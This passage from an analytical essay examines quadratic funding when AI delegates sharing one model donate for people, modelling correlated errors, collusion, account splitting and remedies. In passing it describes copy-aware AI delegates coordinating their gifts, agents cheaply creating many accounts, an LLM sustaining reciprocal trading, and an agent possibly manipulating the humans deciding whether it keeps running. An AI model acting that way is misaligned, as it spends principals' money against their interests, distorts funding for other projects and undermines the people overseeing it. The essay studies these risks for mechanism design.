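Now suppose 100 people use delegates that run on the same model, and only 25 of them value a certain project. If the delegates of those 25 people each give $1, the project receives $625. If the model is biased toward the project and all 100 delegates each give $1, the project receives $10,000. The 75 mistaken delegates spend $75 of their principals' money and cause the funder to pay an additional $9,300.

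The model ballots in the budget votes were much more alike than real voters' ballots, which makes such an error plausible. An ordinary vote would count 75 wrong ballots once each. Quadratic funding also adds matching money for every pair that a wrong donor forms with another donor, so shared errors distort the result more than they would in a vote.

Pasquini proves that, for donors with fixed budgets, the total match is largest when everyone divides their money among the projects in the same proportions. For a hundred donors with $1 each, the match would be zero if each supported a different project, $2,400 if four groups of 25 each supported a different project, and $9,900 if everyone supported the same one.

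Buterin and colleagues worry about deliberate collusion, in which donors agree to inflate their gifts and share the proceeds, but they also explain why such a cartel tends to break down. In their example, 100 members give $1,000 each under a rule that pays a tenth of the full quadratic amount. A member who secretly gave nothing would be about $800 better off, so every member is tempted to cheat.

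Delegates that follow a shared default may never face that temptation. When all four delegates in the earlier example give $20, one of them could gain about $2 for its principal by cutting its gift to $9, but a delegate that simply follows the default wouldn't look for it. The overpayment could therefore last, even though nobody agreed to it, and nobody could detect it from the agents' messages.

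Delegates that know they are copies could do even more damage. If each of the four expected the others to match its choice, as in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, its best gift would be $144 (the last row of the table).

A shared scoring rule can lower overall welfare even when it looks like the best choice to each decision-maker, because everyone then makes the same errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed this in 2021, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their result.

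### When the pool is fixed

Real funders don't pay whatever the formula demands. On Gitcoin, as Miller and colleagues describe it, the organizers calculate each project's match and then scale all the matches by the same factor so that they add up to the pool:

match paid = pool × (the project's match under the formula ÷ the sum of all projects' matches)

A shared error then costs the funder nothing more, but other projects lose money. Suppose four projects each have 25 supporters who give $1 each, and the pool holds $2,400. Each project receives its full match of $600. Now suppose the delegates of the 75 people who support the other three projects each give an additional $1 to the first. Its match under the formula rises to $9,900, and the total for all four rises to $11,700, about five times the pool. After the matches are scaled down to fit the pool, the first project receives $2,031 and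 the other three receive $123 each.

Each mistaken dollar moved about $19 of matching money. If people's benefit rises with the square root of funding, as in the four-person example, the total benefit from the four projects falls by 17 percent, even though the donors spent more.

A popular model could also control a much larger share of the match than of the donations. Suppose 60 of 100 donors use a model that sends $1 from each of them to one project, while the other 40 split into groups of ten, with each group giving $1 per donor to a different project. The model's project receives 60 percent of the donations and 91 percent of the match.

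Matching money runs short quickly. Pasquini studied two Gitcoin rounds from 2020 and divided the matches due under the formula by the money available. In the first round, this ratio ended near 20 in two of the main categories and near 12 in the third. In the second, it approached 50 in two categories and 120 in the third. When donors unexpectedly enlarged the first round's pools by 25 percent, the ratio dipped slightly and then kept rising, so a larger pool is unlikely to solve the problem.

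The first of these rounds also introduced Grants Collections, a feature that let users copy another person's selection of projects. Donors who copied the same selection are a human precedent for AI delegates that share a model, but Pasquini did not measure the feature's effect.

Most Gitcoin rounds limit the share of the pool that any project can receive. With a limit of 25 percent, all four projects in the example would get $600 again. But the limit would also hold a project to $600 if all 100 people really wanted it.

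### Changing the assumptions

The four-person example assumes that each delegate knows what the project is worth to its principal. Suppose instead that a delegate mistakes the 6 in 6√F for a 4 or an 8, with equal probability. It then gives $4 or $16, and its principal loses $1 either way. If the four delegates make these errors independently, the surplus falls by an average of $4, to $140. If they all make the same error, it falls by $16, to $128. In a group of n people with such values, shared errors reduce the surplus by n times as much on average as independent errors of the same size.

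The best gift also depends on what others give when a project is useless below a certain level of funding, so a delegate has to predict the other donations. Buterin and colleagues suggest letting donors withdraw their gifts until a deadline, so that nobody is left paying for a project that can't go ahead.

A second assumption is that each person uses one account. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) studied voting rules in which an account's power is the square root of its tokens. Splitting the same tokens equally among n accounts multiplies that power by √n. In a funding round, giving $9 from one account adds 3 to the sum of square roots, while giving $1 from each of nine accounts adds 9. If one of the four donors used four accounts and gave $9 from each, the project would receive $441. That donor's net gain would rise from $63 to $90, but the surplus would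 fall to $63.

The incentive is even stronger if the donor secretly controls the project. Buterin and colleagues calculate that someone who poses as 20 donors receives twice what they put in, even when the rule pays only a tenth of the quadratic amount. Bennett and colleagues prove that fixed fees and minimum balances for each account reduce the advantage of splitting but don't remove it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that the danger is acute in quadratic voting when AI agents can cheaply create many accounts.

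Identity checks help against fake donors but not against correlated delegates. In the 100-delegate example, every account belongs to a different real person. Identity checks don't stop trades between donors either. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* that two voters with different favorites can each multiply their voting power by √2 under quadratic voting if both give half of their tokens to the other's favorite. With quadratic funding, two people with $100 each could do the same and raise each project's funding from $100 to $200.

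Such a trade is a prisoner's dilemma, but Pasquini shows that it can last when rounds repeat indefinitely. He also found that at least 20 percent of contributions by members of project teams were reciprocated. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat, and a delegate that played the same way could keep such trades going for years.

The example also assumes that the match comes from outside and never runs out. If the four people had to pay the match in equal shares and took this into account, each would give about $2.94, and the surplus would be about $118 instead of $144.

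If the pool could pay only a tenth of the match under the formula, each donor would give about $2.93 and the project would receive only $15. The surplus would be $78, not far above the $63 without a match. Giving nothing would still cost the principal money, but only about $1, compared with $9 when the match is paid in full. Free-riding therefore carries a small penalty when a project has few donors and the pool can pay little of the match.

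Pasquini's later paper, *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022), analyzes a version that distributes only the pool and keeps the donors' gifts for future rounds. It shows that this version divides a limited pool optimally if everybody has full information. Without full information, a donor may pay more than the project gains. A delegate that donates out of habit would be especially prone to this loss, because each gift makes it more expensive to shift the remaining money.

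### What organizers could change

Organizers could require principals to state a budget, including the most their delegate may give to any project and whether it may leave money unspent. This would limit the habit of giving $20. A limit that is too low does fairly little harm in the four-person example. If every delegate could give at most $5, the surplus would be $135, compared with $109 when all four give $20. But a budget limits only the amount given, so a hundred delegates with $1 each could still send it all to the wrong project. A low limit also prevents people from showing that they value one project far more than another.

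Donors could also disclose which model they used. Organizers could then see whether a project's support came mostly from one model and, if so, ask its donors to check their gifts. Donors would lose some privacy, and organizers would struggle to verify the answers, especially those from people who copy a chatbot's list and donate by hand.

The name of the model may also provide too little information, because donors who use models from different companies may still make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how much the models' judgment has in common, because all the forecasts are compared with the same outcomes. Two forecasters who always gave a probability near 50 percent would have almost perfectly correlated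 errors without sharing any particular belief about the questions.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends requiring different operators and software when a group of agents must approve an action. An organizer can require this of a small panel of agents but can hardly assign models to thousands of donors.

A discount for correlated donors would reduce the match directly. Miller and colleagues designed one for Gitcoin called Connection-Oriented Quadratic Funding. It sorts donors into groups and pays a match only when different groups support the same project. If each group were the users of one model, 100 delegates on the same model who each gave $1 would bring a project $100 and no match. That would prevent the error in the earlier example, but the 25 people who truly wanted the project would also lose their match. If those 25 were the only donors and were split evenly among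 five models, the project would receive $125 instead of $625.

Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it grouped them by the projects they supported. This method could also group AI delegates that make identical choices, even if nobody discloses which model they use. Of the 38 rounds that Miller and colleagues counted after the rule's introduction, 32 used it alone or blended with ordinary quadratic funding. All eight round managers they interviewed thought the rule distributed money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. One objected that it penalizes people who reach the same conclusion independently.

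No formula can fully remove that objection, because good projects also produce agreement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models seem to agree too much depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models and on which models and questions one includes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of the problem by checking whether two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Funding-round organizers rarely know which donations were wrong, so they would have to choose the size of the discount partly by judgment.

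Finally, the principal could confirm each donation. This would protect people from gifts they didn't want, but it would use up the time delegation was supposed to save, and many people may approve without looking. If half of the 75 people who don't value the project reject the gift, the project still receives about $3,900, compared with $625 if all of them did. Even if 90 percent reject it, the project receives about $1,060. Because the match grows with the number of pairs of donors, a few careless approvals still add a lot to the project's funding.

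*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) goes further in its proposal for governing AI agents. Only verified humans may contribute for or against letting an agent keep running, and a quadratic formula weighs the two sides. The agent holds no funds. The proposal leaves open how to stop the agent from manipulating the people who decide. Donors who must approve each gift would face a milder form of this problem if they learned about the projects only from their delegate.
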